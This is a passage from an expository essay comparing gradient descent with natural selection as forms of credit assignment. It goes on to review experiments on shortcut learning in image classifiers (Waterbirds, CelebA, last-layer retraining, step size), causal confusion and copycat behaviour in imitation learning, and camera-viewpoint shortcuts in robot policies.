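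The tangent kernel predicts this spillover. To calculate it for two inputs, list the rates at which each parameter would change the network's output on the first input, and do the same for the second. Then multiply the lists entry by entry and add up the results. For the mushroom with itself, this gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. For the mushroom with the lampshade, it gives 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. The effect of a small training step is then:

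change in outputs = K × direct pushes

K is the table of kernel values for all pairs of inputs. With the squared-error loss, the direct push on an input is the step size times its remaining error, or zero if the input isn't in the training data. A push of 0.1 on the mushroom and none on the lampshade changes the mushroom's score by 0.1 and the lampshade's by 0.06.

This has the same form as Lande's equation, with K in place of G. The lampshade's score changed because it was connected with something else that training favoured, which makes it like the loudness of the hearts. So behaviours can still free ride even when credit is divided exactly among parameters. Researchers have measured this kind of drift in language models.

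The connection in K comes from shared parameters, which makes it more like a gene with two effects than like two genes that happen to occur together. Recombination couldn't separate the two effects, but more training data could. If the engineer added the lampshade to the training set, a push of 0.156 on the mushroom and −0.094 on the lampshade would raise the mushroom's score by 0.1 and leave the lampshade's unchanged. In a deep network, the kernel changes with the parameters, so these figures would apply only to a single small step.

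### Random mutations that follow the gradient on average

Several results derive gradient descent from natural selection. The simplest assumes that a genome is a list of continuous numbers and that fitness depends only on those numbers. A parent has two offspring, one an exact copy and the other with a tiny mutation, which is equally likely to be in any direction. The fitter offspring is more likely to become the next parent, with a probability that depends only on the difference in fitness. The average change from one parent to the next then points along the fitness gradient.

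The reason is symmetry. Suppose fitness rises with the first number in the genome and doesn't depend on the second. A mutation of (0.01, 0.01) is as likely as one of (0.01, −0.01), and as beneficial, so over many repetitions their effects on the second number cancel. Mutations that raise the first number are selected more often than those that lower it, so the net change is an increase in the first number.

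But an actual lineage gets one of these mutations, not their average, so the second number changes whenever the first does. Suppose a lineage accumulates 100 beneficial mutations in a row, each changing every number in the genome by 0.01 up or down. The useful number rises by 1, and a useless one typically drifts by about 0.1. With 10,000 useless numbers, their combined drift is a distance of about 10, ten times as far as the useful number moved. Gradient descent would have left all the useless numbers at their starting values.

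So two processes can have the same average motion even though only one of them produces free riders in each run. We can also learn little from the average about how a process assigns credit. When mutations are tiny and equally likely in all directions, only the slope of the fitness function distinguishes one direction from another. Any search that tends to keep improvements will then follow the gradient on average, whether it tests each parameter separately or only the organism as a whole.

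Gradient descent and natural selection also differ in their noise. Engineers usually use stochastic gradient descent, which calculates the gradient on a small random batch of training examples. Suppose half the photographs push two weights up by equal amounts and the other half push both down. The pushes cancel over the whole training set, but any particular batch moves the two weights together. In the simple mutation model, the weights would drift independently. A changing environment could restore the correlation (dry years might favour both large bodies and deep bills, for example), but that would require a more complicated model.

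The simple model also leaves out sex and competition among many mutants. A version with sexual reproduction gives a similar result if the whole population eventually interbreeds, an organism's fitness doesn't depend on the traits of others, and mutations are too small to affect one another's usefulness. Real populations often violate these conditions. For example, they split into species, and competition can make a trait's value depend on how common it is.

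Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, proved a stronger result for a method that tries random changes to a network's parameters and keeps the best. They based it on a model from population genetics in which selection is strong and mutations are so rare that each one spreads or disappears before the next arrives. If the loss is smooth, the gradient isn't zero, and the steps are very small, the expected distance between the method's step and a stochastic gradient step shrinks to zero as the number of changes tried at each step approaches infinity. In that limit, free riding disappears from the individual steps, not just from their average, because the best of infinitely many changes leaves useless parameters unchanged.

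No real search comes close to this limit in a large network. Kucharavy and colleagues calculated how likely a random direction is to fall within a given angle of the gradient, and judged that coming within even 30 degrees was unrealistic with more than 100 parameters. Their formula gives a chance of about 1 in 10³¹ for 100 parameters.

But a random change doesn't need to be that close to the gradient to be useful. Kucharavy and colleagues trained a network with 9,854 parameters to recognise handwritten digits by trying only 20 random changes per step. After 800 steps, its accuracy was above 60 per cent. The changes that lowered the loss were at roughly right angles to one another, as random directions are.

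The method could therefore make progress while assigning credit very crudely. If the loss is nearly linear over the length of a step, the best of 20 random directions in a network of this size has only about 2 per cent of its length along the gradient. Almost all of the movement in each successful step would then have been kept without helping to reduce the loss. The network improves because the small useful part adds up over many steps, while the rest mostly points in a different direction each time.

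### Evolution with a prescribed amount of drift

Grimmer derives stochastic gradient descent from population genetics in another way. His model follows a small group within an asexual population so large that its evolution is predictable. The group's average genome moves by the group's variance multiplied by the gradient of log fitness. The variance acts as the step size, and random differences between generations in what the environment favours correspond to the changing batches.

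Mutation makes the group more varied in every generation. To keep the variance small enough for the formula to hold, Grimmer repeatedly splits the group into narrower ones and picks one at random to follow. This choice shifts the average genome, which he interprets as genetic drift. The drift must have a particular size:

variance of drift = variance from mutation − increase in the group's variance

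If the step size stays constant, the drift has the same variance as the mutations. If, for example, mutation adds 0.01 to the variance in each generation and the step size falls from 0.10 to 0.08, the drift must have a variance of 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent lacks this drift, so a faithful simulation of evolution would have to add it. The derivation also assumes that mutations are equally likely in all directions, that fitness doesn't depend on how common a genome is, and that the logarithm of fitness is close to quadratic across the group.

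Adam needs a further change because of its momentum. Without current selection, a group in Grimmer's model can move only by random drift, whereas Adam can keep moving steadily in the direction of past gradients. His modified version gives the group extra variance in that direction, which amplifies the effect of any current gradient that points the same way but has no effect when the current gradient is zero. He also makes the scaling of each step depend only on earlier gradients, because a group's variance can't depend on selection that hasn't happened yet. On a standard test problem with a narrow, curving ridge, both the original and the modified Adam reached the peak.

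Grimmer objects that Frank's formula classifies optimisers without identifying an evolutionary process that would produce them, and that Frank adds the noise term instead of deriving it. Grimmer's own result is a stronger claim about evolution than Frank's formula. But a group that follows the gradient can still belong to a population full of free riders, because Grimmer's method can divide the same population into groups in many ways.

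Suppose pumping and loudness now vary continuously, with the bell-shaped distribution that the model uses, and have the same variances of 1 and covariance of 0.8 as before. One can divide this population into groups in which the two traits vary independently, each with a variance of 0.2. The averages of the groups then carry the remaining variance of 0.8 and the whole covariance of 0.8. If the logarithm of fitness rises by 1 per unit of pumping, the response divides like this:

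| Source of change | Pumping | Loudness |
|---|---|---|
| Selection within groups | 0.2 | 0 |
| Some groups growing faster than others | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Whole population | 1 | 0.8 |

Apart from drift, each group behaves like gradient descent and moves only in the useful direction. But groups with strong hearts also tend to have loud ones, so the population gets louder as these groups come to outnumber the others. The descriptions of the single group and of the whole population are both correct, and in both, selection is for pumping, not loudness. Training a single network is like having only one group, with no others to outgrow it.

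*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) proposes a broader category that includes both natural selection and gradient descent. Arthur calls it cumulative selection and defines it as requiring features that vary randomly, states that differ in how long they persist, and enough continuity for later changes to build on earlier ones. It doesn't require reproduction or a population. He illustrates its power with a lock of 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters. Guessing the whole combination at random once a second would take about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stops once it shows the right letter, the search takes about ten minutes, even when the letters have to be found in order.

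Much of that improvement comes from credit assignment, since the lock has to register which individual letters are right. Arthur counts stochastic gradient descent as cumulative selection because parameters tend to change quickly when the loss is far from its minimum and slowly when it is near. He acknowledges that the variation isn't purely random, because the gradient steers it, and compares this with selective breeding. But in a network, the fact that a weight keeps its value is a poor sign that it is useful. Under plain gradient descent, a weight that never affects the loss keeps its starting value indefinitely, while a useful weight may change at every step.

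These comparisons concern how a process responds to a given loss or fitness function, but that function can itself favour a spurious correlate. Suppose an engineer evolved a population of mushroom classifiers by letting those with a lower loss on the training photographs reproduce more. As in the earlier case, the gills match the toxicity exactly and the blue cloth has a correlation of 0.9 with it. If the weights varied equally and independently across the population, the population's reliance on the cloth would at first grow nine tenths as fast as its reliance on the gills, just as in gradient descent. Even perfect recombination would not prevent this, because selection would favour the weight on the cloth for its own effect on the loss.

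## Experiments with planted shortcuts in supervised learning

The calculations about the blue cloth assumed that someone had already measured both the cloth and the gills. A network trained on real photographs can pick up many features, and nobody knows beforehand which ones it will use, so researchers plant a spurious correlate in the training data. They choose how often it agrees with the label, train a network in the usual way, and test it on examples where they have broken the correlation. The drop in accuracy shows how heavily the network relied on the correlate.

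Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, defined a shortcut as a decision rule that works on new examples of the same kind as the training data but fails on examples that differ systematically. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. Rules based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all fit these pictures. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned their locations. A convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in a picture, would not have taken this shortcut. Which feature a network learns to use therefore depends on its design as well as the data.

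### Simple features and available features

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network relies on the simpler of two features when both predict the label equally well. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the labels using that feature alone. One piece is enough if all the positive examples lie above zero and all the negative ones below, while labels that alternate in seven bands require six.

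In their image experiment, each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Four standard image classifiers learned the task perfectly. Shuffling the digits among the pictures left the networks unable to tell the classes apart, while shuffling the vehicles barely changed the outputs. Yet one of these networks reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

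Shah and colleagues then made the simple feature less reliable, so that it could give the right answer at most 95 per cent of the time, while each of the complex features was always right. Small networks still relied only on the simple feature and got about 95 per cent of new examples right. They scored between 98 and 100 per cent on their training examples, more than the simple feature allows, so they had fitted many of the exceptions without learning the complex features that explained them. When the researchers removed the simple feature from the data, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100 per cent, which shows that the shortcut had lowered their accuracy even on new data of the same kind.

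*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* varied the predictiveness and availability of features separately. The researchers generated examples with two features, then made one of them more available by multiplying it by a larger number. The core feature alone gave the right answer 90 per cent of the time. Because the two features were noisy and partly independent, even the best possible classifier would use both, so the researchers measured how far a network's reliance on the shortcut exceeded that classifier's.

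In one set-up, the shortcut was right 85 per cent of the time and 64 times as large as the core feature. On the features before this rescaling, the best classifier would give the core feature about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut. The trained networks relied on the shortcut much more than this classifier would. Linear networks showed little of this bias, even though scale determined the split between the gills and the cloth when the two always coincided. Here the features often disagreed, so the data probably determined the right weights for a linear model.

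The researchers also derived an approximate rule for a wide two-layer network whose units switch on and off. Such a network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of:

scale × distance between the two labels' averages, in standard deviations

For features that are right 90 and 85 per cent of the time, the distances are in the ratio 1.28 to 1.04, so by this rule the less predictive feature wins once its scale is more than about 1.24 times the other's.

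Size has the same effect in pictures. When the labels depended on the colours of a circle and a square, an image classifier relied too much on the larger shape, even when its colour was less predictive. This may partly explain why networks rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does. But availability is hard to separate from predictiveness once training has begun. Lim and colleagues measured availability from the network itself and found that a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the label increased.

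### Birds on the wrong background

The best-known planted shortcut is in Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that about 95 per cent of waterbirds appeared over water and the same share of landbirds over land. The network had to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land.

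Researchers usually measure worst-group accuracy in these experiments. They sort the test pictures into groups by label and shortcut (here, two kinds of bird on two kinds of background) and report the network's accuracy on the group where it is lowest. A network that ignored the background would do about equally well on all four groups.

After ordinary training, the network got 97.3 per cent of test pictures right on average, but only 60.0 per cent in the worst group. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task was to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people were men. The figures there were 94.8 and 41.1 per cent. Both networks had classified almost every training picture correctly, including those in the rare groups, but what they had learned about those groups did not carry over to new pictures.

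Like the blue cloth, the planted background lowers the training loss but has no bearing on the correct answer. These experiments confirm that gradient descent also credits such features in real networks.

### Retraining the last layer

A network that fails on ducks in forests may still have learned something about ducks. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested their Waterbirds networks on the same birds against plain grey. With the original backgrounds, worst-group accuracy fell sharply as the correlation between bird and background in training got stronger, from 91.9 per cent with no correlation to 73.8 per cent when the background matched the bird 95 per cent of the time and 38.4 per cent when it always did. On grey, all three networks scored about 94 per cent.

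The network's output for a complete picture was also close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. The network had evidently learned both features and was adding them with the wrong weights.

If so, correcting the weights should be enough. The last layer of a classifier takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. For Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues froze the earlier layers and replaced the last with one trained on about 500 pictures in which every combination of bird and background was equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent. The same method raised it from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent on CelebA, and from 65.9 to 74.7 and from 55.6 to 70.1 per cent on two text-classification tasks.

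The network could not have learned about birds from the new pictures alone. When the researchers retrained every layer from scratch on the balanced set, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 35.6 per cent. Retraining the last layer lowered average accuracy on the original mix of pictures from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent, because the background had helped to predict the bird there.

In another test, a small network without any earlier training learned to classify digits whose colours usually matched their labels. This table gives its worst-group accuracy:

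| Training pictures with the matching colour | Ordinary training | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 77.3% |

Ordinary training gave 94.5 per cent accuracy when there was no correlation. An accuracy of 0 means that colour outweighed shape whenever the two conflicted, but shape may still have had some influence.

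These results show that the network had learned the core feature as well as the shortcut through gradient descent, even though learning one feature tends to shrink the gradient for another. The network relied on the shortcut mostly because of how much weight its last layer gave each feature.

### How much of the core feature did training supply?

Some of the features may not have come from the biased data. The Waterbirds networks had first been trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that includes many birds. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) took one of these networks before any training on Waterbirds and trained only a new last layer on balanced data. Its accuracy in the worst group was 88.2 per cent, compared with 92.9 per cent for a network that had also been trained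 on Waterbirds, so most of the useful bird features were already present after ImageNet training.

When Kirichenko and colleagues started from random weights instead, ordinary training on Waterbirds gave a worst-group accuracy of 6.9 per cent, and retraining the last layer raised it only to 53.9 per cent. But Waterbirds is a small data set. On CelebA, which has more than 160,000 training pictures, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8 to 85.0 per cent, also from random weights. The CelebA result is better evidence that ordinary training on biased data can build the core feature.

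Features that a network learned for the shortcut can also be useful for the core task. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with pictures like Shah's, in which the top half showed a 0 or a 1 and the bottom half contained the core feature. In one version, the bottom half showed a 7 or a 9, and each always appeared with the same top digit. After training on these pictures, the network could identify the bottom digit with 99 per cent accuracy when given a new last layer. But a network trained only on the top digits reached 92 per cent, presumably because digits share similar strokes. Only the difference between these accuracies is clear evidence that the first network had learned about the bottom digit.

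When the bottom half was a car or a truck and the halves always agreed, the network did no better than one that had seen only digits, which scored 61.4 per cent. With exceptions in 1 per cent of the training pictures, it beat the digits-only network in every version and did almost as well as a network trained on the core feature alone. So Shah's result holds in its extreme form when a simple shortcut is perfectly reliable and the core feature is much harder to learn. A few exceptions are often enough for the network to learn the core feature, but not to give it the right weight.

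Retraining the last layer has other limits. Standard ImageNet classifiers tend to classify objects by texture instead of shape. When the two conflicted, one such network chose the shape 21.4 per cent of the time. Retraining its last layer on pictures without the usual textures raised this to 34.0 per cent, while training the whole network on those pictures gave 81.4 per cent. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) examined the method on medical images and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but leaves the network susceptible to spurious correlations. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) found that the method's accuracy on coloured digits dropped substantially when the mix of examples within the rare group changed.

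Better pre-training seems to improve a network's features more reliably than it improves how the network weights them. Izmailov and colleagues compared 78 image models on CelebA. Models with higher average accuracy generally had higher worst-group accuracy after the last layer was retrained, and the best reached 92.2 per cent. Before retraining, the highest worst-group accuracy was 51 per cent, and the model that reached it did not have the best average accuracy.

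### Changing the outcome without changing the method

All these networks learned by gradient descent, but how much they relied on the shortcut varied widely. The most direct way to reduce that reliance is to change the training data. Networks trained on a subset of Waterbirds with equal numbers of images from each group reach a worst-group accuracy of 89.1 per cent, according to figures that Kirichenko and colleagues collected.

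Sagawa and colleagues kept all the data but gave the training procedure each picture's group label. Their method, group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), lowers the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, instead of the average loss. The groups serve as separate environments because the relation between bird and background differs between them. The method helps only while some group still has a substantial loss. Once the network had fitted every training picture, little loss remained to reduce, and on CelebA group DRO did no better than ordinary training. When the researchers stopped training early, group DRO reached 86.0 per cent on Waterbirds and 88.3 per cent on CelebA.

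Izmailov and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ordinary network and of one trained with group DRO. Retraining raised the ordinary network's worst-group accuracy from 68.8 to 91.1 per cent, while the group DRO network's went from 90.6 to 90.0. The extra information about groups had mainly improved the weights in the last layer, rather than what the network had learned about birds.

A stronger penalty on large weights lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0 to 21.3 per cent in Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary networks, as one would expect if the penalty encourages a network to spread its reliance over correlated features. The penalty also stopped the network from fitting the exceptions. Longer training helped, at least up to a point. Networks stopped after a few passes through the data got only 6.7 per cent on Waterbirds and 25.0 per cent on CelebA, compared with 60.0 and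 41.1 per cent after full training. On a text task, the length of training made almost no difference.

Step size can matter as much. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) trained each type of network with a range of step sizes, the largest between 10 and 10,000 times the smallest, depending on the experiment. Each network was generally trained until it classified every training example correctly, then tested on data where the shortcut carried no information. Accuracy on this data tended to rise with the step size, until the steps became so large that training failed. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracies for some of the networks. ResNet18 and ResNet50 are convolutional networks with 18 and 50 layers.

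| Core feature | Shortcut | Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of a digit | Its colour | Fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Shape of a digit | Its colour | ResNet18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Shape of a digit | Its colour | ResNet50 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Dim digit | Bright digit beside it | ResNet50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| Object in a photograph | Digit beside it | Fully connected | 35.2% | 35.4% |
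| Object in a photograph | Digit beside it | ResNet18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |

Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to confident mistakes. A network usually learns the shortcut first, so it gets the ordinary examples right and the exceptions wrong. Large steps make its weights grow quickly, which makes it more confident in both its right and its wrong answers.

Suppose there are two labels and 2.5 per cent of the examples are exceptions, as in the experiments with coloured digits and pairs of digits. As before, each example pushes on the weights with a strength equal to the probability the network gives to the wrong answer. If the network gives the shortcut's answer a probability of 90 per cent, that strength is 0.1 for each ordinary example and 0.9 for each exception. The exceptions then supply 19 per cent of the total push, and this share rises to 96 per cent when the probability of the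 shortcut's answer is 99.9 per cent.

A network trained with small steps can gradually approach a confidence of 97.5 per cent, where the gradients from the examples that fit the shortcut and from the exceptions balance, and then memorise the exceptions one by one. A large step can take its confidence well past that point, and the exceptions then produce large gradients against the shortcut. In one experiment with large steps, nearly all the units that responded mainly to the core feature after the first ten or so steps still did so at the end of training, while units that responded mainly to the shortcut often changed.

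Across step sizes, a network's final accuracy correlated strongly with the largest share of the loss that came from exceptions at any point in training. That supports the explanation, although the researchers say they are far from a complete account. For ResNet18 on coloured digits, accuracy also varied with batch size, from 68 to 90 per cent, and with momentum, from 68 to 91 per cent. Training further after the network had fitted every example made little difference with either large or small steps.

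Larger steps helped less on real photographs. In a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) pretrained on ImageNet, worst-group accuracy on CelebA ranged from 40.9 to 48.2 per cent. Most experiments with planted shortcuts have used image classifiers, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, called for more work beyond images and beyond classification. It is still unclear how far the results on step size and last-layer retraining apply to the largest language models.

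### Who decides which feature is core?

The networks in these experiments are given no information about which feature the researchers regard as core. Geirhos and colleagues point out that nothing in the pictures of stars and moons favors shape over location. People expect the network to use shape because they would use it themselves.

Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the roles in Waterbirds by training the network to identify the background, which made the bird the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4 per cent when bird and background matched in 95 per cent of the training pictures, and 36.1 per cent when they always matched. These figures are close to those for the original task. A general preference for backgrounds can't explain the network's mistakes, because the bird had too little influence in the original task and too much in this one.

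People can sometimes reasonably disagree about which features are core. In one experiment with the celebrity portraits, *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* used "attractive" as the label to predict and smiling as the feature to ignore, though many people would say that a smile makes a face more attractive. Izmailov and colleagues used chest X-rays in which most patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain in their chest. The drain is a shortcut for a doctor trying to find untreated patients, but an excellent clue for someone sorting old X-rays by diagnosis.

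The choice of features also limits what researchers can discover, since they can only break correlations they have thought of. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature, which is why earlier studies relied on artificial combinations such as coloured digits. Even such artificial datasets can contain shortcuts that nobody planted. The Waterbirds dataset has far more landbirds than waterbirds, and Lim and colleagues found that this imbalance had become a second shortcut.

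## Experiments on imitation and on learning from reward

Unlike those classifiers, a robot affects what its cameras see next, so spurious correlates can mislead it in new ways, but its actions can also expose them. An imitator, which learns to copy recorded actions, only observes which features went with which actions, whereas a learner that samples its own actions and receives a reward runs a kind of experiment.

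### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) introduces causal confusion, in which a learner mistakes a correlate or an effect of the demonstrator's action for its cause. In the paper's example, an engineer trains a network to drive by having it predict, from video, how a human driver uses the pedals. This is ordinary supervised learning, which roboticists call behavioural cloning. The dashboard has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes.

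In the recordings, the brake light on the dashboard correlates almost perfectly with braking, so a network that brakes whenever the light is on has a low training loss. On the road, the light comes on only if the network is already braking, so the network never starts to brake for a pedestrian. A network trained with the dashboard covered has to rely on seeing the pedestrian, and it drives better despite having less information.

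The blue cloth would mislead the mushroom classifier only if somebody photographed mushrooms in a different setting. The brake light becomes an unreliable cue as soon as the network takes over the pedals, even in the same car on the same road. In the recordings, the light reliably indicated braking because a human had already decided to brake for some other reason.

To test this, de Haan and colleagues trained networks to copy expert programs in two simple control tasks and three Atari games. In one version they added the expert's previous action to the input, shown in the games as a small number in the corner of the screen. Both versions predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings they had not seen. But when acting for themselves, the networks with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to match the networks without it, or never matched them. In Pong, the networks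 that saw the extra number played worse even though they predicted the expert's actions slightly better.

The paper also points to earlier results from a realistic driving game. A network that received the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that did not, but it averaged 6.49 collisions in testing, compared with 3.38 for the other network. The numbers varied widely between runs.

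More careful statistics on the recordings might not have helped. In one of the control tasks, a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The car's position and speed determined the expert's action, and the expert's previous action was the added correlate. Position, speed and previous action carried 0.38, 0.71 and 0.65 bits of information about the next action. A standard method for discovering causes checks whether a variable still carries information once the previous state and action are known. All three then fell below 0.03 bits, so the method would have concluded that none of them was a cause. The test fails because the previous state and action almost completely determine the present state, so the present state adds very little information.

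De Haan and colleagues proposed intervention as a remedy. They trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs by hiding a random selection of them during training. The network then acted in the task with different subsets, and the researchers used the total reward from each attempt to estimate how much each input helped. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has 14 inputs and therefore 16,384 possible subsets, but the search found the right one after tens of attempts. The robot then did nearly as well as if the previous action had never been in the input. The search was this quick because the researchers assumed that each input helps or harms independently of the others.

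Asking the expert what to do in states where the subsets disagreed also worked in the two control tasks, though not in the Atari games. DAgger, an older method that asks the expert about the states the learner reaches, needed hundreds of questions to reach similar rewards in the valley task and tens of thousands in Hopper.

This remedy requires each input to represent a single variable, because no subset of mixed inputs leaves out only the previous action. When the researchers scrambled the valley task's inputs so that each number mixed several variables, the reward fell from −140 to −165 when the remedy used questions to an expert, and from −137 to −145 when it used trial attempts. For the Atari games, they first had to train another network to convert the screen into roughly separate variables.

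They also tried GAIL, a method in which the imitator acts throughout training and learns to make its whole runs resemble the expert's. In Hopper, GAIL learned about equally well with and without the extra input, as one would expect if acting during training prevents the confusion. It took around 1,500 attempts, however, and never got above chance on the Atari games.

### Copying the last action

A network can often infer the previous action even if nothing displays it. Two successive video frames show how a car is moving, and therefore roughly what the driver was doing with the pedals. The network may then learn to repeat that action, a failure that Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) called the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. In their example, a car waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. A network that repeats the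 driver's last action is right at every moment except when the driver switches pedals, but it would never leave the light if it drove by itself.

Copying leaves so little error that there is very little gradient to train the network to use the traffic light. This is a case of gradient starvation in which the shortcut is especially good.

An imitator that repeats its own previous actions should be more predictable than the expert it learned from. Wen and colleagues trained imitators of six simulated robots on pairs of successive observations, then tried to predict each action from the nine before it. The imitator was easier to predict than the expert in all six tasks, and in Hopper its prediction error was an eighth of the expert's. Across the tasks, imitators whose actions were more predictable than the expert's tended to earn less of the expert's reward. One two-legged walker kept its right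 knee straight until it fell over, and some imitators of a running robot never started to move.

To discourage copying, the researchers trained a second network to predict the previous action from the imitator's internal summary of what it saw, and trained the imitator so that its summary made this difficult. The second network also received the correct next action, so the summary could keep whatever the two actions had in common. In Hopper, this raised the reward from 293 to 683, although the imitator's error in predicting the expert's next action grew tenfold. Further limiting how much information the summary could carry raised the reward to 1,086, still well below the expert's 1,780.

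However, in five of the six tasks, the plain imitators did better with two observations than with one. A single observation did not show how fast anything was moving, so the frames that revealed the previous action also contained information the robot needed.

Newer robot controllers can have the opposite problem, with actions that depend too little on earlier ones. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied diffusion policies, which produce a sequence of actions by starting from random numbers and gradually removing the noise. In imitators of the older type, the link between one action and the next was still stronger than in the demonstrations. In diffusion policies, it was 10 to 100 times weaker than in the demonstrations. Training diffusion policies to reproduce their past actions as well as predict future ones roughly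 tripled their performance when they received long histories.

Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, found that how far ahead a policy has to predict also matters. One of their simulated robots had to enter a seven-digit code, which required keeping track of how many buttons it had pressed. The researchers compared how well its internal features revealed that number on expert recordings and on the robot's own attempts. The features were worse on its own attempts by a factor of 7.2 if the robot had learned to predict 10 actions at a time, but only by a factor of 2.9 if it had learned to predict 50. Longer predictions may have helped because repeating the last movement is a good guess for the next instant but a poor one for several seconds later.

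Mark and colleagues then tried the most direct fix, training the robot to report the number of buttons pressed. Its reports on new expert recordings improved, but on its own attempts their accuracy fell from 86 to 18 per cent, and its success rate fell from 55.5 to 19.0 per cent. The experts seldom fumbled, so the robot could learn to count from details of a smooth performance that disappeared once it made a mistake. They concluded that the underlying problem was that the recordings covered few of the possible histories. Their method gives the robot only a few key moments, such as each button press, so that a clumsy attempt and a smooth one look alike.

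### Robots that follow the camera

Large collections of demonstrations contain correlates that nobody put there on purpose. The widely used Open X-Embodiment collection has over a million recorded attempts, but it consists of many smaller sets that different laboratories recorded in their own rooms, with their own cameras and tasks. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, told three robot models trained on it to put a spoon on a towel. All three tried to pick up a can of cola, a task from a different part of the collection.

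Xing and colleagues also derived how strongly such a collection ties the camera's viewpoint to the task. If two equally large sets have no viewpoints or tasks in common, the strength of the tie, on a scale from 0 to 1, is:

strength = 4 / (C + 4)

C measures the variety within the sets, in bits. It is the sum of four entropies, one for the viewpoints and one for the tasks in each set. If each set has one viewpoint and one task, C is 0 and the viewpoint predicts the task perfectly. If each set has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks, combined independently, each entropy is 2 bits. C is then 8, and the strength falls to a third.

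Varying the viewpoint helps only if different tasks share viewpoints. When the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own, one model's success on new combinations of task and viewpoint dropped to zero. They also trained a real robot arm, controlled by a model called π0, on one task seen from one camera and another task seen from a second camera. With the cameras exchanged, it succeeded 20 per cent of the time and often did the wrong task. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras, it succeeded 75 per cent of the time and stopped choosing its task by the camera. The added demonstrations made the viewpoint a less reliable guide to what the robot should do, without showing either original task from its missing viewpoint.

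The model matters as well as the data. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) trained several models on the same two simulated tasks, each with its own viewpoint, and then gave each instruction with the other task's viewpoint. π0 followed the viewpoint in 99 per cent of attempts and its successor π0.5 in all of them. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did, although it completed the instructed task only 10 per cent of the time. Replacing only the part of SmolVLA that processes images and language made it follow the viewpoint in many attempts.

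The researchers blocked the flow of information at different layers and found that the images pushed every model they examined towards the wrong task in the early layers. In SmolVLA, later layers used the instruction to correct this. So all these models had picked up the correlate, but they differed in how much it affected the final action. This is similar to the Waterbirds result, where retraining the last layer changed the influence of a background that the networks had already learned to detect.

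Their remedy, task scrubbing, trains the visual features to keep changing so that a second network can't guess the task from them, which makes the instruction a more reliable guide. In π0, it cut the rate of following the viewpoint from 99 per cent to zero and raised success from zero to 48 per cent. Results were less reliable in π0.5, where one of three training runs still followed the viewpoint about 90 per cent of the time. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate method, which trains the robot to predict future features that don't depend on the look of the scene. In a set of tests with altered visuals, this method succeeded 69.1 per cent of the time, 11.4 percentage points more than the best alternative in the comparison.

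The record of a car's own motion can act as a shortcut for driving models, much like the brake light. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes how planners can rely on this record and largely bypass the camera images. A car that has been going straight at a steady speed usually continues to do so, whatever is in front of it.

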